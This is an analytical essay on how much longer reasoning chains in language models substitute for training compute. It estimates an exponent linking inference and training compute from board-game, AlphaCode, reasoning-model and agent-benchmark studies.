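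This curve is steep but soon reaches its ceiling, whereas OpenAI's rises steadily over a factor of 10,000. Khatri and colleagues also measured it at a much smaller scale than o1's, on problems held out from the training set, where gains are probably easier to get than on AIME. ScaleRL is good evidence that the slope depends on the method, but it doesn't show that frontier developers have doubled the slope of their own curves.

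Short training runs don't show where such a curve will bend. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended the runs to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, in line with the S-curve.

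The slope also depends on the base model. In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the slope increased roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. Longer pre-training also made it steeper in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. A rule based on o1 and o3 may therefore not hold for a much stronger base model.

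Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that training with a penalty on long thinking produced gains that grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its answers again. In the middle stage, the model used tokens more efficiently, which is the kind of gain that Ord's method attributes to training. Meta doesn't report the size of that gain.

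### What can a base model do with more tokens?

Ord's rule stops applying when a model has had almost no reinforcement learning. One reader of his article objected that Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as an earlier version with almost none. By the rule, that earlier version should match Grok 4 if it gets 100 times the tokens, which is hard to believe. The objection doesn't apply to the OpenAI curves, because they begin with a model that has already had some reasoning training. Ord himself says this training enables a model to make productive use of chains 30 times as long.

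Experiments mostly support the objection. A model that hasn't been trained to think at length may not use a larger token budget. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) found that a small Qwen model nearly always finished its answer before using up a 16,000-token segment, so a method for extending its reasoning rarely had anything to extend.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave a base model more compute in another way. They first trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning alone, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then applied power sampling to the original base model. This method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions to which the model assigns a high probability. It helped slightly on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME. Answers were still limited to 8,192 tokens, so the experiment tests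 the effect of more computation, not longer chains.

The base model does much better with a perfect checker, solving 30.0% of the AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts. Those attempts took about eight times as many tokens as a single answer from the trained model. But the trained model solved 40.0% when it also had 16 attempts. With many more attempts, the advantage of training can disappear. Cheng and colleagues most often found that training raised accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solves, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

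Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute. It also accepts Ord's point that this is largely because the trained model can make use of longer outputs.

### Why the shares don't add up

Ord's method first adds the training, at the base model's length, and then adds the tokens. The opposite order would give the base model the tokens first and then train it. The table shows both orders for MATH Level 5, in points above the base model's normal score.

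| | At the base model's length | At 30 times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | Unknown |
| Reasoning model | 6 | 34 |

If the base model gains nothing from the extra tokens, all 34 points come from training in the second order. Averaged over the two orders, longer thinking then accounts for 14 points, or 41% of the gain. If the base model gained 10 points instead, the average would be 19 points, or 56%. The share from longer thinking would be 82% in both orders only if the base model gained as much from the extra tokens as the reasoning model did.

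The evidence suggests that the unknown number is small. If so, about 6 of the 34 points come from training alone, and most of the other 28 require both the training and the longer chain. Users have to pay for the tokens to get those 28 points, as Ord points out, and they can't get most of them from a base model.

Zhang and colleagues show that thinking longer and reinforcement learning are closely connected. They let the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy and nearly doubled the average length of the answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

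Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Keeping that opening and then using the base model's preferred token where the two models disagreed recovered about half. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. Zhang and colleagues warn that such percentages overlap and shouldn't be added together.

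The length of thinking allowed during training also affects how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on each training attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook the model with the shorter limit, and its fitted performance ceiling was higher. A developer that kept attempts short to save compute would have measured a smaller gain from reinforcement learning.

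## What is the exchange rate between inference compute and training compute?

When a model thinks 30 times as long, its score rises as if its developer had trained it with more compute. To say how much more, we need an exchange rate. Suppose inference compute grows by a factor r, and training compute would have to grow by a factor M to improve accuracy by the same amount. A simple way to relate the two is

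M = r^a

If a is 1, increasing inference compute tenfold is equivalent to increasing training compute tenfold. If a is 0.5, it is equivalent to increasing training compute only about threefold. Training compute here mainly means pre-training compute, whereas Ord's rule of ten times the training for three times the tokens was about reinforcement learning.

### A ratio of two slopes

Suppose that accuracy in log-odds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each kind of compute:

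log-odds = constant + b₁ × log₁₀(training compute) + b₂ × log₁₀(inference compute)

Multiplying training compute by M adds b₁ × log₁₀(M), and multiplying inference compute by r adds b₂ × log₁₀(r). The two gains are equal when

log₁₀(M) = (b₂ / b₁) × log₁₀(r), so a = b₂ / b₁

The exponent, a, is the slope of the thinking curve divided by the slope of the training curve. For o1 on AIME, the thinking slope was about 1.39. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 on that test requires a training slope of 3.34, which gives a = 0.42. If the training slope were half as steep, a would be 0.83, so the exponent is at least as uncertain as the training slope.

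The table gives M for several exponents.

| Increase in inference compute | a = 0.4 | a = 0.5 | a = 2/3 | a = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 30 times | 3.9 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 18 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 10 | 22 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 32 | 100 | 355 |

The relation holds only where both curves are straight. Once longer thinking stops helping, *a* falls to zero. If more training has stopped helping but longer thinking hasn't, no value of *M* gives the same gain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk through a network of learned skills. In some conditions, the model's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. In others, reasoning brings out abilities on tasks where larger models had stopped improving.

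The equation also gives every model the same thinking slope, which the evidence doesn't support. In *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025), smaller models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained more from a larger thinking budget than bigger ones. In an analysis for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took about nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. These slopes are in percentage points, so they partly reflect where each model started on its S-curve.

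### From board games to language models

The idea of an exchange rate comes from game-playing programs, which have long combined a trained network with a search through possible moves. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the rate for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then varied how many positions some of the networks searched before each move, from 1 to 512.

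Jones measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A difference in Elo corresponds to the odds of winning, so it is a log-odds scale and the formula applies directly. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in inference compute, until the search was down to a single position and there was nothing left to save. That gives

a = log₁₀(10) / log₁₀(15) = 0.85

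Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less compute at inference than in training, and was surprised that the two were close. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) extended the Hex experiment and compared it with other techniques. The last column is calculated from their figures.

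| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex, weaker players | 10 times | 40 times | 0.6 |
| Search in Hex, near-perfect players | 40 times | 13 times | 1.5 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 0.5 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 10 times | 28 times | 0.7 |
| Chain of thought | No estimate | No estimate | – |

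Even within one game, the exponent more than doubles as players get better. The sampling rows are for programs written by AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. "Cheap checking" means the system can test every program, and "costly checking" means it can submit only ten. The million-fold figure is an extrapolation over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it.

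Each row is also an average over a range that needed a cutoff. They set it where the marginal rate worsened to 6 to 1, so the last part of each trade is much worse than the average.

Chain of thought is the technique closest to what a reasoning model does, but it could not be quantified in 2023. Users could ask a model to work step by step or not, with no setting in between, so there was no curve to fit.

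### Does 1,000 times the inference replace 100 times the training?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord interprets both sources as showing that a model needs roughly 1,000 times the inference compute to match the gain from 100 times the training compute, which makes a equal to 2/3. He wanted to express inference scaling in GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last.

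Jones's published rate doesn't give Ord's figure of 1,000 times the inference compute for 100 times the training compute. At Jones's rate, 100 times the training compute replaces 225 times the inference compute, and Jones never made a network search 1,000 times as many positions. Ord's figure matches the less favourable end of a range from Villalobos and Atkinson. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or that a model can break into easier parts, they expect a developer to save a factor of about 100 in training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times the inference compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord had taken a wider range from the same two sources, with ten times the inference compute often worth between 3 and 10 times the pre-training compute. That puts the exponent *a* between 0.5 and 1.

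The sources and Ord also measure the increase in inference from different starting points. Villalobos and Atkinson compare two systems that perform equally well, a small model doing extra work and a large model doing none. But the small model's ordinary answers are cheaper to begin with. If developers increase model size and training text in proportion, 100 times the training compute makes a model ten times as large, and each of its tokens takes ten times the computation. A small model that uses 1,000 times as much inference compute as the large one has therefore multiplied its own by 10,000. In general,

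1 / (a counted from the model's own inference) = 1 / a + 0.5

so an exponent of 2/3 becomes 0.5.

A user who raises a model's thinking budget would naturally compare the result with that model's own shorter answers. Measured from that baseline, Villalobos and Atkinson's range becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times the inference for 100 times the training compute, and Ord's figure moves to the favourable end of the range. Villalobos and Atkinson's AlphaCode example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The small model needs a tenth of the training compute but uses about 30 times as much inference as an ordinary larger model. Yet they say it needs 1,000 times the inference to imitate that larger model, apparently counted from its own baseline. Model size alone wouldn't explain a gap that large, and they don't explain it.

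Ord's 1,000-for-100 is therefore a reasonable round number, but neither source states it, and neither measured it for chains of thought.

### A small model against one 14 times its size

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, tested the trade between inference and training compute directly on a language model. They gave a small version of Google's PaLM 2 extra inference compute, either by training it to revise its own answers or by using a second model to score each step of a solution and guide a search. On MATH problems, they compared the results with a single answer from a model that had about 14 times as many parameters.

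They gave both models the same total compute. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and inference takes 2, so a model with M times the parameters costs M times as much to train on the same text and M times as much to run. If the small model spends the difference on inference, it can multiply its inference compute by

r = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, divided by the number it was trained on. A model that will answer few questions has a small R, and the saving from cheaper training goes a long way on each of them. The table gives r for the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested, and the exponent at which the two models would tie.

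| R | r for the small model | a needed to tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 0.48 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 0.64 |
| 22 | 16 | 0.96 |

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy questions, the small model generally did better than the large one even at the highest R, which suggests an exponent near or above 1. On medium questions, it tended to do better when R was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little, so the exponent must be close to zero. A single exponent for the whole test would average over these differences.

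The way Snell and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty favours the small model in this comparison. They chose the best method for each difficulty level, but didn't count the compute for the 2,048 attempts per question that they used for sorting. They also sorted the questions using the correct answers, which a user wouldn't have.

On a sufficiently easy test, extra inference compute can appear to replace a very large amount of training compute. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 when the smaller model used a well-chosen search method. The best method depended heavily on the difficulty of the problem and on the reward model that scored the candidate solutions. A full comparison would also include the compute used to train that reward model, since the small model relies on its scores.

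### Two answers for reasoning models

Jones, Villalobos and Atkinson, and Snell and colleagues did not use reasoning models. Applying the formula to a reasoning model requires rough arithmetic with figures from other sources, and two obvious ways of doing it give different results.

The first starts from Ord's exponent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as its predecessor's answers, and

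30^(2/3) = 9.7

which is almost exactly Ho and Berg's central estimate of 10 for the gain from reasoning.

The second starts from Ho and Berg's even split between training and longer thinking. Half of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 3.2. Extended thinking multiplied the length of Claude's output by 10 to 20, so

a = log₁₀(3.2) / log₁₀(10) = 0.5, or log₁₀(3.2) / log₁₀(20) = 0.38

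The match in the first calculation depends on longer thinking having produced the whole 10-fold gain, with no contribution from reinforcement learning. If longer thinking produced 80% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, the exponent over a 30-fold increase would be 0.54. The second calculation understates the effect of longer thinking, because Ho and Berg attributed some of the effect of longer answers to training.

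The starting point accounts for more of the gap. The second calculation compares Claude with itself at shorter lengths, and an exponent of 2/3 between two different models corresponds to 0.5 when a model is compared with itself. With both corrections, the two methods each give around 0.5.

However, this agreement depends on combining a compute-equivalent gain of 10, a central figure for several pairs of models, with token counts from Claude alone. The index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a gain of about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 21 for o1. Attributing half of each gain, on a log scale, to the same 10- to 20-fold increase in tokens gives exponents of 0.23–0.30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.51–0.66 for o1. A plausible range for the exponent in reasoning models is therefore about 0.25 to 0.7.

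MIRI's analysis gives a higher figure from more recent models. Portilla grouped public results on GPQA Diamond by training compute and number of tokens, averaged the best ten in each group, and looked for where each group reached 70%. Models with ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million output tokens for the test, while those with more needed 111,300. He describes this as a factor of 10^1.4, or 25, which would make a equal to 0.71. But dividing the two token counts gives a factor of 14, which would make a equal to 0.86.

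This method mixes models from different developers and years. Models that write more tokens are often newer or better trained for reasoning, which exaggerates the benefit of writing more and raises the estimated exponent. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, which lowers it, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

### What would settle the exponent?

The best test would be to train a family of models with the same method and different amounts of compute, then run each at several thinking lengths. This would measure both slopes on the same questions and show whether the thinking slope changes as models grow.

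The two gpt-oss models allow a small version of this experiment. OpenAI released them together, and users can run both at low and high effort. Comparing the models at the same effort gives a training slope, and comparing the efforts within one model gives a thinking slope. Dividing the thinking slope by the training slope gives *a*. Portilla calculated all four slopes for each benchmark, but his article plots only the ratio between the two models' thinking slopes.

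The larger gpt-oss model uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token as the smaller one, so it makes little difference whether we count tokens or FLOP. But each slope is based on only two points, so noise could change it a lot, and the effort settings don't fix the number of tokens. Both models have also had reasoning training, so their exponent would measure what a better-trained reasoning model is worth, whereas Ho and Berg measure their gain against ordinary models.

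For most current models, only the thinking slope is available. *Exstill* cites results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which averaged 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at low effort and 76.3% at high effort, where it used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. That is a gain of 1.15 in log-odds per tenfold increase in tokens, not far below o1's. To calculate an exponent, we would also need to know how much DeepSeek's scores would rise with more training compute alone.

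Researchers would also have to agree on how to count inference compute. *Kinetics* (2025) compares Qwen3 models of several sizes on AIME 2024, first by FLOP and then by a measure that also counts reading earlier tokens from memory. By FLOP alone, it often seems best to let a small model think for longer before moving to a larger one. With memory included, the 14-billion-parameter model is more efficient than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even at accuracies below 40%. Doubling Qwen3's parameters increases the memory needed per token of context by only 18%, so a small model that thinks for longer loses much of its advantage.

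### What limits the multiplier

M stops growing once more thinking no longer improves accuracy, although the formula sets no upper limit. If a model's accuracy levels off after a 30-fold increase in thinking, M stops at 30^a, which is 4 to 10 for values of a between 0.4 and 2/3. Villalobos and Atkinson expect most techniques to trade one or two orders of magnitude of compute on each side, and combinations of techniques to trade two or three. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

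Problems that a model never solves at any length impose their own limit. Suppose a model solves half of a test's questions now and could never solve a quarter of them. Unlimited thinking would take it to 75%, a gain of 1.10 in log-odds. With a training slope of 1.25 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute,

M can be at most 10^(1.10 / 1.25) = 7.6

A higher exponent would let the model reach this limit with fewer tokens, but it would not raise the limit. A larger training run could raise the limit if it taught the model to solve some of the remaining questions.

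In Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found a similar limit on training. Larger networks could not reach perfect play without more search, and as players approached perfection, the range over which training and inference compute could replace each other shrank to zero.

When extra compute goes into many attempts, the system also needs a way to identify a correct one. In the AlphaCode results, repeated sampling could replace a factor of 1,000 in training compute when the system could check every program, but only a factor of 10 when it had to choose ten to submit. Brown and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics between coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and the share solved by voting among the attempts.

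With a poor judge, making more attempts can even reduce accuracy. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a simple mathematical model that draws k answers and selects one by an imperfect score. The error keeps falling as k grows if the score is close enough to the truth. If the score is far off, the error rises beyond some best value of k, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that score well. They also found a best k in tests where Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small R1-Distill model answered grade-school word problems and other language models judged the answers. In their theory, the advantage of inference compute over more training data shrinks as tasks get harder, as Snell and colleagues had found in practice.

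A single long chain of thought doesn't need a separate verifier, but the model still has to identify a correct answer when it reaches one.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

So far, the exchange rate has compared models that already exist. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, ask how a developer should train a model when it already knows how much inference compute each answer will get. With N parameters, D training tokens and k samples, the two budgets are

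training compute = 6ND and inference compute = 2Nk

so a smaller model can learn from more text and make more attempts. The usual rule, from DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. It gives the best single-attempt performance for a fixed amount of training compute, and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards.

Roberts and colleagues predict results in two ways. The first extends Chinchilla's formula for a model's loss, a measure of error, with a term for the number of samples:

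loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The last term equals G for one sample and can't fall below zero. Unlimited sampling therefore reduces the loss by at most G, which also limits the multiplier.

For the second method, which predicts coverage, Roberts and colleagues fit a beta distribution to success rates across questions, and its shape changes with the model's loss. The average success rate alone can't predict coverage. For example, a model that always solves one question and never solves another has an average success rate of 50%. Ten independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success, but the model's coverage of the two questions stays at 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

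They fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Four of the eight tasks came from existing benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and SciQ, a set of science questions. The other four were synthetic tests of factual recall, arithmetic, causal reasoning and spatial reasoning. Both methods favoured much smaller models trained for much longer than Chinchilla's rule recommends.

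Roberts and colleagues checked the prediction by training 21 new models on more text than the rule allows for. The table compares two models on LAMBADA with the same training compute and the same inference compute per token. The middle columns are calculated from the two budget formulas.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 million | 21 | 2 | 27.3% |
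| 37 million | 3,100 | 27 | 49.9% |

The best of the longer-trained models beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks, although on one set of science questions the scores were only 0.14% and 0.07%. The longer-trained models kept their advantage after further training on the three tasks that had training sets, but the recommended amount of text was somewhat lower.

The exchange rate therefore depends on more than training compute. These two models took the same compute to train, but the smaller one can make about 12 times as many attempts for the same inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson describe a related trade for single answers, in which a developer uses 16 times the training compute to make a model that performs as well with a fifth of the inference compute.

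The result is for coverage, so it applies only if there is a way to pick out the right answer from 27 attempts. Roberts and colleagues extend their predictions to training runs of 10^25 FLOP, but the largest models they trained used 2.56 × 10^19, about 400,000 times less. Their formulas also use the number of separate samples, not the length of a chain of thought, so they don't show whether a small model trained for longer would gain as much from thinking 27 times as long.

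## Does the multiplier hold beyond mathematics and science questions?

Ho and Berg's estimate that reasoning was worth about ten times the training compute comes from three mathematics and science tests that ask for short answers a program can check. Much of what people ask language models to do has no such answer, and the gain on those tasks could be much smaller.

### Which benchmarks improve?

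As a wider check, Ho and Berg took every pair of a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, and compared the two groups' average scores on each benchmark. The reasoning models scored essentially no higher on about 10% of the benchmarks, and more than five percentage points higher on most of the rest.

A gain of five points can correspond to quite a small multiplier. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 in log-odds. With the slope of 1.25 from the GPQA Diamond example, the compute-equivalent gain is

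10^(0.20 / 1.25) = 1.4

Going from 90% to 95% would be worth a factor of 4 in training compute. Ho and Berg didn't calculate multipliers for the wider collection, and the slope differs between tests. Their comparison is good evidence that reasoning helps on most benchmarks, but not that it helps by a factor of 10.

Scores on two benchmarks barely changed. In GeoBench, the model has to give the latitude and longitude where a photograph was taken, and in Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, it has to write a coherent and engaging piece of fiction. OpenAI reportedly also found that o1-preview improved little on GPT-4o in personal writing and editing.

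Ho and Berg suggest such tasks are harder to train for. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can check a mathematical answer far more easily than it can judge a story. Developers have also put a lot of effort into mathematics. GeoBench probably depends heavily on how well a model interprets images, which a longer chain of thought may not improve. It also depends on stored knowledge. A model that never learned which countries use a certain road sign can't work it out by thinking longer.

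Neither explanation fits every case. VPCT also uses images, but reasoning models do notably better on it. AidanBench tests creative, open-ended answers, and o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models differ in much more than reasoning. Ho and Berg think both explanations are probably right in general, but they find it hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

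### Benchmarks favour checkable questions

Benchmark makers like closed questions with definite answers because they are easy to score, and developers like them for reinforcement learning for much the same reason. Ho and Berg point out that a collection of benchmarks therefore contains too many of the tasks on which reasoning training works best.

Suppose reasoning has a multiplier of 10 on checkable tasks and 1 on everything else. If 90% of benchmarks are checkable, the average multiplier on a logarithmic scale is 10^0.9, or about 8. If only half of real work is checkable, the average there is 10^0.5, or about 3. Epoch AI chooses benchmarks for their importance to AI progress or their economic relevance, which may reduce this bias toward checkable tasks but doesn't remove it.

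The bias could also shrink as training methods improve. Ho and Berg mention OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which used general techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. In their 2025 comparison, they expected the benefits to spread but remain largest where answers are easy to check.

### Harder puzzles take more tokens

Puzzles of adjustable size can test how well models reason as a task gets harder but its rules stay the same. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind at each level. The table gives accuracy and average output length for GPT-5 and for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

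| Difficulty | GPT-5 | Tokens | Kimi K2 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,200 | 77.1% | 10,600 |
| Easy for people | 69.5% | 10,200 | 56.2% | 29,700 |
| Normal for people | 58.1% | 17,300 | 41.0% | 43,800 |
| Hard for people | 5.7% | 19,900 | 1.0% | 61,300 |

Berdoz and colleagues conclude that the models have fundamental limitations that more computation alone won't fix. But they never varied the token budget on the same puzzle. Each row of their table contains different puzzles, so the table has the same flaw as a plot of finished answers sorted by length. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that token count mainly tracks difficulty.

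Accuracy can collapse like this even if the model reasons equally well at every level. If a puzzle takes n deductions and the model gets each one right 99% of the time,

accuracy = 0.99^n

If a model gets each deduction right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting every deduction right is 84% for 17 deductions, 58% for 54 and 6% for 285. More thinking tokens could help such a model if it used them to check its deductions.

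GPT-5's token use also rose by only 15% between the normal and hard puzzles, even though most of the drop in accuracy occurred there. It may have hit a limit or stopped early. Earlier puzzle research cited by Berdoz and colleagues found that models sometimes reason less as they near the point of failure. Running GPT-5 at several effort settings on the same 105 hard puzzles would show whether more thinking helps. Without that test, we know only that GPT-5 fails on these puzzles with the number of tokens it used.

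Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, used another task of graded difficulty. They gave models a table of trials and asked which two variables determined the outcome. With 3 candidate variables there are 3 possible pairs, and with 16 there are 120. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed close to perfect throughout, while the length of its output grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables. It tended to test pairs one by one when there were few variables, and to use each trial to rule out pairs when there were many.

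DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, soon fell towards chance or zero as the puzzles got harder when it had to answer directly. The gain from reasoning was therefore much larger on the harder versions, at least over the range that R1 could handle. A single multiplier for logic puzzles would depend on how hard the puzzles were, as it does for mathematics.

### Long tasks with tools

An agent is a model that works in steps, running commands or code and reading the results before it continues. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how agents' success changes with their token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models from May 2025 to March 2026. The table compares the budgets typical of published results with the largest budgets the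 researchers allowed. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
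| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, SWE-Bench Pro contains software engineering tasks, and TerminalBench contains command-line tasks. Models could use tools on these three benchmarks, but not on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions, or HealthBench, which tests medical advice.

McFadyen and colleagues see little room for further gains on the two software benchmarks. The SWE-Bench Pro results fit this view, but on TerminalBench the largest budget was only 1.4 times the typical one, and all six models were still improving at that budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

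Even the steepest of these slopes is well below the 30 points per tenfold increase on the o1 chart, but the budgets measure different things. Agents' budgets include text the model reads as well as text it writes, and presumably count earlier steps again each time the model rereads them. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 steps took about 473,000 tokens and 250 steps took about 16 million, or 34 times as many. At that rate, ten times the tokens would allow only about three times the steps. McFadyen and colleagues also limited thinking to 16,000 tokens per step at every budget, so larger budgets allowed more steps and more attempts, not longer individual chains of thought.

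Some of the gains also depend on having a way to check the answers. The models could submit many times, and a run counted as successful if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with automatic feedback on whether each submission was correct, and 8.3 points without it.

HealthBench gives the clearest evidence that longer runs add little on some kinds of work, although the models used little of their budget. Every run without feedback stopped early because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts, the share of cases with at least one answer above the median score rose from 50% to 78%. The models could often produce a better answer, but a user would need a way to recognise it. This supports Ho and Berg's view that gains depend on how easily someone can check the result.

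### Do the gains stay logarithmic?

The gains from more thinking tokens mostly hold in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget, up to 50 million, raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of 71 such tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

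In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 100 million tokens on two longer exercises, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget and didn't level off. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models levelled off on the 32-step exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

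The evidence on software engineering is mixed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the token budget rose from 1 million to 10 million. AISI doesn't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. Even a relative gain would be about 13 points, which is more than either benchmark's slope at the largest budgets, so the curves seem to flatten.

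METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found, in preliminary results, that quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's usual token budget to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

Evaluators often report the score at which a model's curve levels off, but METR (2026) points out that this score isn't well defined if the curve never levels off. In that case, a training-compute multiplier based on the score isn't well defined either. AISI expects that performance on its longer cyber exercises would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

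### More thinking, or longer tasks?

A straight line on these charts may reflect the mix of tasks more than the value of extra thinking. McFadyen and colleagues count each run as zero until it reaches its final score. The average can then rise steadily just because some tasks need more tokens than others, as in Wu's objection to the s1 curve.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for treating these as separate effects. A task that is twice as large takes a person about twice as long, and Redwood Research expects models' costs to grow in roughly the same way at first. AISI's data on 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks support this. The fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, although individual tasks varied a good deal.

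This makes it hard to express the gain as training compute. AISI found that no model could complete the 32-step exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the exercise needs that many, a model stopped at 10 million will fail however much compute went into its training, and no multiplier describes the benefit of letting it continue. The minimum can change, though. McFadyen and colleagues could compare newer models with older ones on six benchmarks, and on four of these the newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.

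On long tasks, too, models fail for reasons other than running out of tokens. AISI calculated time horizons for its cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, lengthened one recent model's horizon sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours. If tokens were the only limit and the number needed grew in proportion to human time, the horizon would have grown about 20-fold.

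Newer models also gained more than older ones from the same increase in budget, most clearly on the cyber tasks. MIRI also found that models trained with more compute gain more per token on harder, longer tasks. On long tasks, extra inference compute is therefore a poor substitute for training, because models with less training gain the least from it.

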